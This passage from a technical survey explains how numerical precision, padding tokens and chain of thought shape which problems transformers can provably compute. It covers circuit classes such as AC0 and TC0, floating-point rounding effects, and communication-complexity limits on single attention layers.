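The constructions need the extra bits for majority gates but not for AND gates. One attention layer copies the whole input into a single wide vector, and the feedforward parts then evaluate the circuit one layer of gates at a time. To compute an AND gate, the network adds each input bit in turn and subtracts 1 after each one. The total ends at 0 if all bits are 1 and below 0 otherwise, even if it saturates along the way. A majority gate needs the difference between the number of 1s and the number of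 0s, which can be as large as n, so Li and colleagues use about log n bits for it.

### Attention span

Exact softmax weights add up to 1, so at most 1/u tokens can have a weight of u or more, where u is the smallest positive number in the format. Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, call the largest possible number of non-zero weights the maximum attention span. They compute it by dividing 1, or the format's largest finite number if that is less than 1, by u and rounding down.

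In the 8-bit toy format, where u is 1/256, the formula gives a span of 256. Rounding to the nearest number can almost double this, because a weight slightly above 1/512 rounds up to 1/256. The theory depends only on the span being finite. The span limits how many tokens can share the weight, but not how far back a token can look, since one token can receive all the weight from any distance.

The argument assumes that the denominator is accurate. With step-by-step rounding, the denominator can stop growing, as the running total of ones did at 8 in the toy format. A hundred tokens with equal scores would then get a weight of 1/8 each, and the weights would add up to 12.5. Saturation has a similar effect and gives every token in the three-bit head above a weight of 1. Li and Cotterell instead let an overflowing sum become infinite, so dividing any finite number by it gives 0.

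### Past-only temporal logic

Because a constant-precision softmax transformer has a finite attention span, Li and Cotterell could describe exactly which languages it recognises. Their network has a fixed width and is the same for all input lengths. It uses strict masking, so each token attends only to earlier tokens and not to itself. The main theorem assumes no position vectors, and the network gives its answer at an end marker after the last token.

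The description uses a fragment of linear temporal logic, whose formulas are true or false at each position of a string. A formula can say which token stands at the current position and can use "and", "or" and "not". The only temporal operator is "past", where past(φ) means that φ is true at some earlier position. A string belongs to the language if the formula is true at the end marker. Two examples are:

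```
past(b and not past(anything))      the string starts with b
past(c and past(b and past(a)))     an a occurs, later a b, and later still a c
```

By the theorem, transformers of this kind recognise exactly the languages that past-only formulas define. The past-only fragment corresponds to a first-order logic that has only two variables and quantifies only over earlier positions. Unlike FO(M), the logic in the log-precision bound, it has no majority quantifier.

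Li and Cotterell also give an equivalent test using automata. A language has a past-only formula exactly when some finite automaton recognises it without ever returning to a state it has left. "Starts with b" passes because the first token determines the answer. "Ends with b" fails because the automaton has to switch back and forth between accepting and rejecting states as new tokens arrive. The language ab, abab, ababab and so on also fails, because the automaton has to alternate between a state for reading a and a state for reading b.

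AC0 circuits can easily recognise both of these languages, so the class is much smaller than AC0. It is even smaller than the class for unique-hard attention. According to earlier work that Li and Cotterell cite, fixed-precision transformers with unique-hard attention and strict masking can recognise the language of any counter-free automaton. A hard-attention head can pick out the most recent token of some kind if it breaks ties in favour of later tokens, but softmax attention has no tie-breaking rule.

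To turn a transformer into a formula, the proof again has to express two sums. The denominator adds non-negative numbers, so the formula only needs to count, up to a fixed threshold, how many tokens contribute each value. Past-only formulas can do this by nesting. For example, past(φ and past(φ)) means at least two earlier tokens satisfy φ. The weighted sum of values has a bounded number of non-zero terms, so a formula can list every possible combination.

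In the other direction, a transformer has to compute past(φ) at every position, which its limited span makes difficult. The obvious method, a head that spreads its weight equally over all earlier tokens that satisfy φ and outputs 1 if there are any, fails when more tokens satisfy φ than the span allows. All the weights then round to zero, and the head incorrectly outputs 0.

Li and Cotterell solve this with a second layer. With a span of 2, the construction works like this:

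```
position                         1  2  3  4  5  6  7
φ                                1  1  0  1  1  0  1
first head                       0  1  1  1  0  0  0
φ and first head                 0  1  0  1  0  0  0
second head, on the row above    0  0  1  1  1  1  1
first or second head             0  1  1  1  1  1  1
```

The first head fails from position 5 onwards, where at least three earlier tokens satisfy φ. The feedforward part marks the tokens where φ and the first head are both 1, which here are positions 2 and 4. The number of marked tokens never exceeds the span, because the first head outputs 0 once too many earlier tokens satisfy φ. The second head attends only to marked tokens, so its weights never vanish. The last row is correct at every position.

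Li and Cotterell show that average-hard attention gives the same class and that letting tokens attend to themselves gives a smaller one. They also extend the theorem from yes-or-no problems to language models. Small transformers they trained stayed within the predicted limits.

The theorem depends on weights that vanish. The three-bit head with saturation and step-by-step rounding can recognise a language outside the class. Suppose each a adds 0.5, each b subtracts 0.5, and the network accepts if the total is positive. The network then rejects any number of repetitions of ab, because the total is 0, but accepts if one more a follows, because the total is 0.5. Li and Cotterell prove that a formula with at most k nested past operators cannot distinguish k repetitions of ab from the same string with an extra a, so no single past-only formula can do what this head does for every number of repetitions.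 The transformer is still in AC0, because it uses the arithmetic of Li and colleagues.

### Floating-point transformers with left-to-right addition

*On the Expressive Power of Floating-Point Transformers* (Park, Park and Hwang, January 2026) uses arithmetic closer to that of actual processors. It assumes IEEE 754 rounding with infinities and adds terms from left to right. Its softmax subtracts the largest score from all scores before taking exponentials, as common software does.

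These proofs also fix the sequence length n first, then determine which functions a network can compute exactly if it can have as many layers and as much width as it needs. Their positive results therefore don't conflict with the AC0 bound, which applies to networks with the same number of layers for all lengths.

In exact arithmetic, a transformer without masking or position vectors cannot make use of the order of its tokens. If the input tokens change places, the outputs change places in the same way and are otherwise the same. Rounding breaks this symmetry. With a 3-bit mantissa (the digits that the format stores after the leading 1), the order of three numbers can change their sum:

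```
(1.125 + 1.25) + 1.25   =  2.5 + 1.25   =  3.75
(1.25 + 1.25) + 1.125   =  2.5 + 1.125  =  3.5
```

Park and colleagues prove that, if all tokens are different, a network can use such sums to work out the order of every token except the first two. It cannot tell which of the first two came first because x + y and y + x always round to the same number.

Their other main result is about functions that respect the symmetry, meaning that the output for a token depends only on that token and on how often each kind of token occurs in the input. For a mantissa of p bits, floating-point transformers can compute all such functions if n is at most 6 · 2^p − 2. If n is at least 9 · 2^p, they cannot. Neither theorem covers the lengths in between. For common formats, the two limits are:

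| Format | Mantissa bits | All such functions up to n = | Not all from n = |
|---|---|---|---|
| fp8 (E5M2) | 2 | 22 | 36 |
| fp8 (E4M3) | 3 | 46 | 72 |
| bf16 | 7 | 766 | 1,152 |
| fp16 | 10 | 6,142 | 9,216 |
| fp32 | 23 | 50,331,646 | 75,497,472 |

These lengths assume that the hardware also keeps its running totals in the listed format. E5M2 and E4M3 are fp8 formats that divide their bits differently between exponent and mantissa.

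The positive result relies on counting further than a running total of ones can. That total stalls at 2^(p+1), where 1 is half the gap to the next number. Park and colleagues instead add the smallest number above 1, which is slightly more than half the gap, so the total keeps rounding up until it reaches 2^(p+2). Each count up to 3 · 2^p − 1 then has a different total. With p = 3, the first total is 1.125 and the 23rd is the ceiling, 32. If one kind of token is too frequent to count, the network can subtract the other counts from n, so the length limit is twice the largest count.

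The negative result uses an input with 3 · 2^p copies of one token followed by 6 · 2^p copies of another. Changing the last copy of the first token to a copy of the second leaves every attention sum the same, whatever numbers the network assigns to the two tokens, so the network cannot distinguish the new counts from the old ones.

Position information helps only if it preserves the differences between tokens. Park and colleagues prove that adding any non-zero number makes some different inputs equal, so the usual method of adding position vectors can erase those differences. With a 3-bit mantissa, 15 + 1 and 16 + 1 both give 16. If the network instead stores the position in a separate entry, all tokens in a sequence are different, and Park and colleagues' theorem about order implies that the network can compute every function on sequences of a given length. An fp8 entry has at most 256 values,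 so sequences of more than 256 tokens need more than one entry for the position.

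## Proofs for models that write extra tokens

A transformer has one vector per token, so a longer input lets it do more computation. Padding tokens, also called pause tokens, are blank symbols added after the input and processed in the same forward pass. In a chain of thought, the model generates intermediate tokens and uses them as input, which takes one forward pass per token. Precision still determines whether a transformer with padding is in AC0 or TC0, but it no longer makes this difference with a long enough chain of thought.

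### Padding tokens as gates

For a single pass without padding, AC0 and TC0 are only upper bounds unless the network is very wide. London and Kanade (2025) showed in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* that, with width of order log n and polynomially many padding tokens, transformers solve exactly the problems in AC0 at constant precision and exactly those in TC0 at log precision.

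The proof simulates a circuit by assigning one padding token to each gate and one to each wire, so an AND gate with 500 inputs takes 501 tokens. The position vectors describe how the gates and wires connect. Two transformer layers simulate one layer of gates. In the first, each wire token copies the value at the start of its wire. In the second, each gate token adds up the values on its incoming wires, and the feedforward part compares the total with a threshold.

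At constant precision, a gate may have more inputs than the attention span allows. London and Kanade avoid this problem with the saturating arithmetic of Li and colleagues. If sums wrap around instead, the network can still compute everything in AC0, but the upper bound fails.

The only proof that padding adds power is for constant precision. Circuits of some fixed polynomial size can simulate the unpadded networks, and AC0 contains problems that need larger circuits. This argument allows a different network for each input length. At log precision, it would require unproved lower bounds for threshold circuits, so padding might add nothing there.

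The proofs are also relevant to quantisation, which stores a trained model's numbers in fewer bits. London and Kanade point out that constant precision for both weights and activations (the values computed during a forward pass) limits a model to AC0. If only the weights have constant precision and the activations keep about log n bits, the padded model can still reach TC0, provided its feedforward parts can compare totals with thresholds exactly.

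### One network for all lengths

The networks in that proof change with input length. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) reaches TC0 with a single network for all lengths, using log precision and average-hard attention. In Merrill and Sabharwal's 2022 paper, a transformer could evaluate a threshold circuit only if the input described it, but padding removes that requirement.

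The proof uses logical formulas similar to those of FO(M), except that the majority quantifier ranges over pairs of positions. On an input of length n, a formula with k variables has n^k possible assignments of positions to variables, and each assignment gets its own padding token. With variables i and j and an input of length 3, there are nine padding tokens, from (1,1) to (3,3). At each padding token, the transformer computes i and j from the token's position, looks up the input tokens at positions i and j, and evaluates the formula piece by piece. To evaluate "for some j" at token (i, j), it averages the truth values over all tokens with the same i and checks whether the result is above zero. For a majority quantifier, it compares the average with one half.

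These averages can involve n² tokens, so the proof needs precision to grow. The number of padding tokens also grows quickly. A formula with three variables needs a billion padding tokens for an input of 1,000 tokens. London and Kanade consider padding to be of limited practical value for this reason, and because models seem to need special training to use it.

### Width, precision and repeated layers

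*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (May 2026) shows that which problems padded transformers can solve depends only on whether precision grows with the input length n. They solve exactly the problems in logspace-uniform AC0 if precision is fixed, and exactly those in logspace-uniform TC0 if it grows. This holds for softmax and average-hard attention and for any width up to a polynomial in n, as long as width times precision is at least of order log n.

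With log precision, even a constant width is enough, because two numbers can encode a position m:

```
( √(1/m),  √(1 − 1/m) )
```

Every such vector has length 1, so its dot product with another is largest when the two positions match. But near m = 1,000, a matching position scores 1 and its neighbour scores only about 1/(8m³) less, or one part in eight billion. Distinguishing the two scores takes about 33 bits, and the number of bits grows in proportion to log m.

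The theorem also extends to looping, in which the model repeats the same block of layers more times for longer inputs. AC^d and TC^d are defined like AC0 and TC0, except that circuit depth may grow as (log n)^d. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that padded log-precision transformers with about (log n)^d repetitions solve exactly the problems in TC^d. The 2026 paper adds softmax attention and shows that, for d of at least 1, constant-precision networks with enough width solve exactly the problems in AC^d. In the constant-precision case, the position vectors must supply the results of divisions that the network cannot do.

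Looping makes constant precision much less restrictive. TC^0 lies inside AC^1, so log n repetitions are enough for a constant-precision network to compute parity and majority. It can compute parity by combining the bits in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, which takes ten rounds for 1,024 bits. More generally, TC^d lies inside AC^(d+1), so growing precision saves at most one factor of log n in the number of repetitions. As d increases, both kinds of network approach NC, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve in a depth of some power of log n.

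Less is known about transformers without padding. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* conjectures that they cannot solve some problems in AC0 and TC0 when width times precision is only of order log n, assuming that larger polynomial-size circuits can always solve more problems.

### Unbounded precision and unlimited steps

A class of networks is Turing complete if it can recognise every language that a Turing machine can. *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (Pérez, Marinković and Barceló, 2019) proved this for transformers with average-hard attention. The proof assumes that every value is an exact rational number and that the network may take any number of steps before it accepts. After each step, the network gets its whole output vector back as input, whereas a language model gets back only a token.

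Later theorems show that running for many steps, rather than having unlimited precision, takes a transformer beyond TC0. Chiang's theorem places average-hard transformers in TC0 when they use exact rationals but only a single pass. In 2024 Merrill and Sabharwal simulated t steps of a Turing machine with a fixed network, about t written tokens and about log t bits per value, according to a comparison in Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*. Their construction doesn't need unlimited precision, but the precision still has to grow with the number of steps.

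The 2019 proof also relies on position vectors. Pérez and colleagues show that without them, their transformer's output depends only on the proportions of symbols in the input. It gives the same output for ab and aabb at any precision and after any number of steps, so it can't determine whether the number of a's is even.

### One gate per token

Li and colleagues showed that precision does not have to grow with the input length n. They proved that a transformer with constant depth, constant precision and width of order log n can simulate any circuit with T gates by writing about T tokens. With polynomially many tokens, such transformers solve exactly the problems that have polynomial-size circuits of any depth, a class called P/poly that includes all of P.

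Each token the model writes is the output of one gate. This circuit computes the parity of two bits, here for the input 1, 0:

```
position   1       2       3          4           5        6
gate       input   input   g1 OR g2   g1 AND g2   NOT g4   g3 AND g5
token      1       0       1          0           1        1
```

The position vector at each place contains the next gate's type and the positions of its inputs. For example, the vector at position 5 specifies the AND of the values at positions 3 and 5. Attention fetches those two values, the feedforward part computes their AND, and the model writes the result as token 6.

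Constant precision is enough because each gate needs only two earlier values. A network of width about log n can put all its attention weight on one position, as in the lookup described earlier, so no step has to average over a long text. Writing each result as a token also lets later steps use it without more layers. Chaining the circuit above computes the parity of n bits in 4(n − 1) tokens, or 3,996 tokens for 1,000 bits.

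For problems that a finite automaton can solve, about n extra tokens are enough for an input of length n. For example, a model can compose 1,000 rearrangements of five objects by writing down the combined rearrangement after each one, which is always one of 120 possibilities. If TC0 and NC1 differ, a single pass that stays in TC0 cannot do this for every input length.

However, the position vectors contain the circuit, so the theorem allows a different network for each input length.

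### Short chains

Li and colleagues also proved that a constant-precision transformer stays in AC0 if its chain has only O(log n) tokens. Suppose n is 1,024 and the model writes ten tokens, each 0 or 1, before it answers. A circuit can test all 1,024 possible chains at once, checking in parallel that every token is the one the model would write after the tokens before it. Only the chain the model would actually write passes this test, and an OR gate outputs its answer.

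The checks need no extra depth because each copy of the circuit already contains the whole chain. In general, c · log n binary tokens give n^c chains, which is still polynomial. For a chain of 100 binary tokens, the circuit would need about 10^30 copies. By the same argument, log-precision transformers with fixed-point arithmetic stay in TC0. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2024) points out that chains of O(log n) tokens don't enable a transformer to solve the hardest problems in NL, the nondeterministic version of L, unless L equals NL. One such problem is whether a directed graph has a path from one given point to another.

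Precision can still change how many tokens a problem needs. For networks of polynomial width, Li and colleagues show that writing T tokens corresponds to a circuit with about T gates, where each gate may compute any AC0 function at constant precision or any TC0 function at log precision. A single TC0 gate can compute majority, so a log-precision network needs no extra tokens for it, while a constant-precision network needs more than O(log n). With any polynomial number of tokens allowed, both solve exactly the problems in P/poly.

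### Turing machines with low-precision softmax

The 2024 construction by Merrill and Sabharwal relies on numerical precision to track the position of the Turing machine's head. Each written token records one step of the machine, including whether the head moved left or right. Uniform attention averages all the moves, counting right as +1 and left as −1. If 600 of 1,000 moves went right and 400 went left, the average is 0.2, and the head is at position 200. Longer runs require the network to represent this average more precisely.

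Brösamle and Eckstein replace the average with explicit binary numbers. If positions have r bits, the model writes out the tape head's position every r steps. To find the current position, it starts from the last one it wrote and adds the moves since then, one per layer. It then binary searches the earlier tokens for what the machine last wrote there, which also takes about r layers. For a million tokens, r is about 20.

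For a run of up to t steps, the network needs depth and width on the order of log t. It needs on the order of (log t)³ parameters. The number of mantissa bits is constant. Attention weights need on the order of log log t exponent bits, and activations need fewer.

Precision can stay this low because every activation should be −1, 0 or 1. Whenever several tokens share the attention weight, they all have the same value, so the exact result is that value. With four mantissa bits, rounding changes each weight, and therefore their total, by at most one part in 32, even with thousands of tokens. An extra feedforward part then moves any entry that is off by up to 1/4 back to −1, 0 or 1. The exponent bits keep weights as small as 1/t from rounding to zero.

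Softmax also gives some weight to tokens with lower scores. Brösamle and Eckstein bound the total error from this by 2n · exp(−β), where β is the gap between the highest score and the next. For a million tokens, a gap of 16 brings the bound below 1/4. In the earlier log-precision constructions, the gap shrinks as the text gets longer, so the network's weights would have to grow polynomially to compensate.

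The paper calculates that bf16 is precise enough for its construction up to about 10^38 tokens. The theorem requires at least four mantissa bits in the attention weights, and neither fp8 format has that many. It also assumes that attention weights and activations are rounded only after they are computed, so it does not cover hardware that rounds the running total during a long sum.

Jiang and colleagues (2026) have the only proof Brösamle and Eckstein know of in which one fixed softmax transformer is Turing complete, and its costs are enormous. The table compares the constructions, leaving out constant factors:

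| Construction | Depth | Width | Bits per value | Tokens for t steps | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) | constant | constant | log t | t | average-hard |
| Li and colleagues | constant | log t | constant | t · log t | softmax |
| Jiang and colleagues | constant | constant | t | exponential in t | softmax |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | log t | log t | log log t | t | softmax |

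### Limits on long reasoning

The single-pass bounds still apply to each token. A constant-precision model in AC0 cannot output the parity of an arbitrarily long input as its first token, even if it could compute that parity over a long chain. The length of the chain also limits the total work. According to London and Kanade, log-precision transformers that write polynomially many tokens solve exactly the problems in P when the same network must handle all input lengths. Such models therefore cannot solve problems that provably take exponential time.

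All the constructions in the table also assume that the model can attend to everything it has written. Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, studied models that attend only to the last s tokens. They fixed the number of parameters and the precision, and let only s grow with the input length n. With average-hard attention and s at least n, these models can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory of order s.

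The proof treats the window as a queue that holds the machine's tape. At each step, the model reads the oldest token in the window and writes a new one at the other end, and the oldest token drops out. Each token also records the machine's current state. The position encoding has to change with s, but the other parameters stay the same. A window of polynomial length is enough for every problem solvable with polynomial memory, although the chain of thought may be exponentially long.

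A deployed model has a fixed context window and fixed precision. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position: The Turing-Completeness of Autoregressive Transformers Relies Heavily on Context Management*, argue that proofs that let either one grow apply to a family of models and do not show that any single deployed system is Turing complete. For a fixed model, Turing completeness depends on how the surrounding software handles text that no longer fits in the window.

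If the software replaces the text in the window with a short summary and then reads on, the system's entire memory has to fit in a fixed number of tokens. The system is then a finite automaton, so it cannot check whether two strings of arbitrary length are equal, however long it reasons. The summarised chain of thought in Brösamle and Eckstein avoids this limit because its window and network grow with the memory the problem needs.

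The software can instead keep the whole text in a queue, show the model the first few tokens, delete the first one and add the model's output at the end. Cui and colleagues prove that such systems solve exactly the problems that can be solved with memory proportional to the input length, and that a window of two tokens is enough. With external memory that it can read and write, the same fixed model could form a Turing-complete system. But if the software can also run arbitrary programs, the system is Turing complete whatever the transformer does.

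## Proofs that give numbers for a fixed input length

A deployed model has a maximum input length, often 131,072 tokens (2^17). Membership in TC0 or AC0 describes behavior as inputs grow without limit, so it does not by itself show that a model must fail at some task on inputs of that length. A few other proofs give explicit inequalities that one can evaluate using a real model's dimensions. Most of these proofs concern a single attention layer.

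### TC0 at a definite length

If TC0 differs from NC1, every log-precision transformer fails to compose permutations of five objects at infinitely many input lengths. If one failed at only finitely many, a circuit family could store the right answers for those lengths, which would put the problem in TC0. Nobody has proved that the two classes differ, and a proof would not have to give a length at which a particular model must fail, since the first failure could come at 100 tokens or at 10^100.

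*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) has the same problem where it derives limits from the conjecture that L differs from NL. It shows that a transformer with log precision can run in logarithmic memory, because a program can recompute each value from earlier layers instead of storing it. If the conjecture is true, such a transformer must fail at some input length on 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions of the form "this or that" can all be true together. Peng and colleagues warn that results of this kind hold only "for instances larger than an unknown size".

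A strong enough lower bound on the size of threshold circuits would give a specific input length at which a transformer provably fails. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) explains why the known bounds are too weak. Every token can attend to every other, so a circuit that simulates one attention layer on n tokens needs at least on the order of n² wires, or about 17 billion at n = 131,072. The best known bounds for threshold circuits of depth d require only about n^(1 + c^(−d)) wires, where c is a constant above 1. This exponent is below 2 at every depth and approaches 1 as the depth grows, so the circuit for even one layer has more wires than these bounds require.

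Proving limits for transformers directly runs into the same difficulty. Chen and colleagues consider encoders, which are transformers without a mask. If someone proved that encoders with a constant number of layers can solve a certain task only if their size grows as a fixed power of n, that would also be a breakthrough for threshold circuits.

### Parity and the depth of an AC0 circuit

For AC0, there is an explicit lower bound. Johan Håstad proved in 1986 that a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with depth d needs at least

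```
2^(c · n^(1/(d − 1)))
```

gates to compute the parity of n bits, where c is a constant below 1. The bound is enormous for shallow circuits but falls quickly as the depth increases. The following values are for n = 131,072 and use c = 1, which makes the bound look stronger than it is:

| Depth d | n^(1/(d − 1)) | Gates required |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 362 | about 10^109 |
| 4 | 50.8 | about 2 · 10^15 |
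| 5 | 19.0 | about 530,000 |
| 6 | 10.6 | about 1,500 |
| 10 | 3.7 | 13 |
| 100 | 1.13 | 2 or 3 |

At depth 6 and above, the bound requires fewer gates than the input has bits, so it is not useful. Circuits for real transformers are far deeper. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction uses nine levels of gates per transformer layer, or 288 for a 32-layer model, not counting the long sums.

Even a better proof could not rule out parity at this length and depth 100, because a small circuit within that depth computes it. Combining bits in pairs, as looped transformers can, takes 17 rounds for 131,072 bits. Each round needs three levels of gates, with five gates per pair, so the circuit has 51 levels and 655,355 gates. Membership in AC0 therefore does not stop a deep enough model from computing parity at any length it will read, although the model's arithmetic might.

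In the AC0 proof of Li and colleagues, the depth of the circuit also depends on how many values the accumulator, the register that holds the running total, can take. Each value is a state of the automaton in the proof, so the automaton has up to 256 states for an 8-bit accumulator, 65,536 for 16 bits and about 4.3 billion for 32 bits. The proof replaces this automaton with a cascade of stages. The circuit for each stage takes the states of the earlier stages as input, so the depths add up.

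Standard versions of this decomposition can use about as many stages as the automaton has states. For a 16-bit accumulator, that could mean tens of thousands of gate levels for a single long sum. This depth does not change with n, as AC0 requires, but it is too large for Håstad's bound to be useful. A shallower circuit may be enough. At 131,072 tokens, a tree that combines the automaton's transitions in pairs needs only 17 rounds, whatever the number of states, but even that is too deep for the bound to be useful. Li and colleagues conclude only that constant-precision transformers cannot count when the input is "sufficiently long".

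To give a useful number, a proof has to account for how the network uses its bits. Park and colleagues did this for rounding, showing that transformers whose sums are in bf16 cannot compute every symmetric function once the input reaches 1,152 tokens. Other proofs count the bits that pass through an attention layer.

### How much one attention layer can pass on

Communication complexity is the study of how many bits people must exchange to solve a problem when each knows only part of it. Peng and colleagues use it to analyse function composition. The prompt first describes a function g ("the mother of John is Helen"), then a function f ("Helen is a doctor"), and ends with a query ("what is the profession of John's mother?"). Both functions have n possible inputs, and f has n possible outputs. For a query x, the layer has to produce f(g(x)) at the query token.

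Suppose Faye knows the function f, Grace knows the function g, and Xavier has to compute f(g(x)). All three know x. Grace can send Xavier any amount of information, but she cannot communicate with Faye. The most useful thing she can send is g(x).

Faye does not know g(x), so her message must let Xavier work out any value of f. There are n^n possible functions f. If she sends fewer than n · log2 n bits, at least two functions produce the same message. They differ at some input z, so if g(x) = z, Xavier cannot tell which answer is right.

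An attention layer passes on information in a similar way. At the query token, the output of one head is

```
(F + G + X) / (F' + G' + X')
```

The numerator is the weighted sum of values before normalisation, and the denominator is the sum of the exponentials. F and F' are the contributions of the tokens that describe f. If the head's output vector has d entries, F has d numbers and F' is one number. With p bits per number and H heads, the layer passes on only H(d + 1)p bits about f. Peng and colleagues conclude that it cannot solve function composition if

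```
H(d + 1)p  <  n · log2 n
```

The feedforward part after the attention layer doesn't help, however large it is, because it cannot recover information that never reached it.

The next table uses H = 32 and d = 128, the dimensions of a layer in the smallest Llama 2 model:

| Bits per value p | Bits passed on, H(d + 1)p | Smallest n at which one layer must fail |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 33,024 | 2,875 |
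| 16 | 66,048 | 5,335 |
| 32 | 132,096 | 9,947 |

Doubling the precision nearly doubles the threshold. The variable n is the number of people in the example, not the number of tokens. If each sentence takes ten tokens, a prompt with n = 5,335 has about 107,000 tokens and would fit in a 131,072-token context window.

The relevant p is the precision of the partial sums F and F', because Faye sends those sums. If the hardware multiplies 8-bit numbers but keeps the sums in 32 bits, the last row applies.

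Dividing the sums into three parts also assumes that addition is associative, which is true for exact sums. If the sum is computed from left to right with rounding at each step, the argument still works if the prompt describes f first, because Faye can send her running totals, which have the same number of bits, and Xavier can continue the sum from there.

In this theorem, failing means giving a wrong answer to at least one prompt. Peng and colleagues also prove a minimum error rate for random functions and queries:

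```
error  ≥  (n · log2 n − H(d + 1)p) / (3 · n · log2 n)
```

Just past the threshold, the minimum error rate that the proof guarantees is close to zero. For 16 bits and n = 5,335, it is about three errors in 100,000 queries. At twice that n, it is 18%, and it never exceeds a third. Real layers could do much worse, because the proof assumes Faye can use the best possible code, whereas an attention head can only send sums of a particular form. Peng and colleagues consider these sums a very poor way to encode a function.

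The proof's biggest limitation is that it covers only one layer, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that it does not work for more. They also show that a single layer with a chain of thought needs on the order of √(n/(Hdp)) steps to apply a function many times in a row. Their proof puts a factor of 1/100 in front of the square root, so with the same 32 heads and 16 bits, the bound only reaches one step when n is about 655 million.

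### Comparing strings with one bit too few

The same kind of counting gives an exact precision threshold for the simpler task of deciding whether two strings are equal. *Every Bit Counts* (Chakrabarti, Pitassi and Alman, 2026) studies a layer with one head whose output vector has a single entry. The head passes on a numerator and a denominator of p bits each, or 2p bits in total. The paper proves that for every p, and every input length above 4p tokens, this layer can compare strings of 2p − 1 bits with p bits of precision but not with p − 1. For example, the minimum precision for comparing 15-bit strings is 8 bits.

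In the impossibility proof, each number has p − 1 bits, so the head passes on a message of at most 2p − 2 bits about the first string, y. There are twice as many possible strings as messages, so two strings share a message, and the network cannot always determine whether y equals the second string, z.

The theorem only requires the network to be right when the strings have odd length and y is no larger than z as a binary number. The impossibility proof still holds under these promise conditions. If two strings share a message, let z be the larger one. Then y could be either string without breaking the promise, and the network would give the same answer in both cases.

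The positive half needs a particular input layout. Each token holds one bit, and with m = 2p − 1 the order is

```
0, y1, y1, y2, ..., ym, z1, z1, 0, z2, ..., zm, 0, ..., 0, answer
```

where the last token is a placeholder for the result. Each string's first bit appears twice and there are extra zeros, which the construction uses to avoid overflow in the numerator.

For p = 4, the strings have seven bits, and the fixed-point format holds the integers from −7 to 7 after scaling. The network compares the first four bits in the numerator, where it computes y − z + 1. It compares the last three bits in the denominator, where it flips the bits of y and adds z. With y = 1011 010, the flipped bits are 101, or 5:

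```
                    numerator             denominator
z = 1011 010        11 − 11 + 1 = 1       5 + 2 = 7
z = 1011 011        11 − 11 + 1 = 1       5 + 3 = 8, overflows
z = 1100 000        11 − 12 + 1 = 0       5 + 0 = 5
```

If the strings are equal, the numerator is 1 and the denominator is 7. If they differ, either the numerator is at most 0 or the denominator overflows, because y is promised to be no larger than z. The feedforward part can distinguish these cases. 11 and 12 are too large for the format, so the first token in the layout contributes −7, and two copies of y1 contribute 4 each instead of one copy contributing 8.

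This construction requires an overflowing sum to become infinite. In the saturating arithmetic of Li and colleagues, 8 would be capped at 7, and the strings in the second row would look equal. The impossibility half does not depend on how overflow is handled.

Without the repeated bits, Chakrabarti and colleagues can prove only a two-bit gap in precision, instead of a one-bit gap. They also prove an exact floating-point threshold for attention without softmax and a nearly exact one for attention with softmax. In those results, each token holds several bits, because otherwise softmax would exponentiate the exponent bits again and cause overflow.

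The limit on string length rises with the number of heads and the length of their vectors. By the same count, one layer with 32 heads and vectors of length 128 cannot compare strings of more than 33,024 bits at 8-bit precision or 66,048 bits at 16-bit precision, which is 4,128 bits for each bit of precision.

Chakrabarti and colleagues argue that their result explains why models lose accuracy when numbers are stored and processed in fewer bits, but a calculation for BERT-base, one of their examples, doesn't support this. This 2018 language model lost several points on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, with 8-bit activations. Each layer has 12 heads of length 64, so it passes on 12 · 65 · 8 = 6,240 bits. A token from the model's vocabulary takes about 15 bits, so the counting argument leaves room to compare passages of more than 400 tokens, and most GLUE sentences are much shorter.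 The model also has 12 layers, while the theorem covers one. Another problem they mention, the occasional very large activation that fits badly into a low-precision format, seems a likelier cause.

### Limits that more precision cannot remove

For some tasks, enough precision removes the limit altogether. Kozachinskiy (2024), in *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision*, gives palindromes as an example. To recognise a palindrome, a network has to compare the first half of a string with the second half in reverse. Let a1, a2, a3 and so on be the bits from the left end and b1, b2, b3 and so on the bits from the right end. One attention layer can compute a number proportional to

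```
(a1 − b1) + (a2 − b2)/10 + (a3 − b3)/100 + ...
```

This is zero only if the string is a palindrome, so a small feedforward part can complete the check. The head's vector can have the same dimension at every input length, but the number needs on the order of n bits. If the number of bits grows more slowly than every fixed power of n, the vector's dimension must grow as some fixed power of n.

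Kozachinskiy proved that a single layer cannot solve function composition for large n, even with infinite precision, unless the vector or the feedforward part grows with n. His proof uses the VC dimension instead of counting bits, because a single real number can hold any amount of information. The VC dimension measures how flexible a class of yes-or-no functions is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can shatter, meaning that for every way of labelling those inputs yes or no, some function in the class gives exactly those labels.

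Kozachinskiy's version of the task is to decide whether φ(φ(1)) = 1, given the list φ(1), φ(2), ..., φ(n). He considers lists in which φ(1) is between 2 and n and every other entry is 1 or 2. The answer is yes exactly when the entry at position φ(1) is 1. For n = 4, if the entries at positions 2, 3 and 4 are 1, 2 and 1, the answers are yes, no and yes as φ(1) goes from 2 to 4. Any pattern of answers can be produced by choosing these entries. A network that solves the task therefore shatters the n − 1 possible values of φ(1), with the other entries selecting the function.

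But those entries affect the output only through d + 1 real numbers, their contributions to the numerator and the denominator. The network then performs a limited number of additions, multiplications, divisions and comparisons. Goldberg and Jerrum proved in 1995 that functions with few real parameters and few operations have a small VC dimension, however many digits the parameters have. For large enough n, this VC dimension is less than n − 1, which contradicts the claim that n − 1 inputs are shattered.

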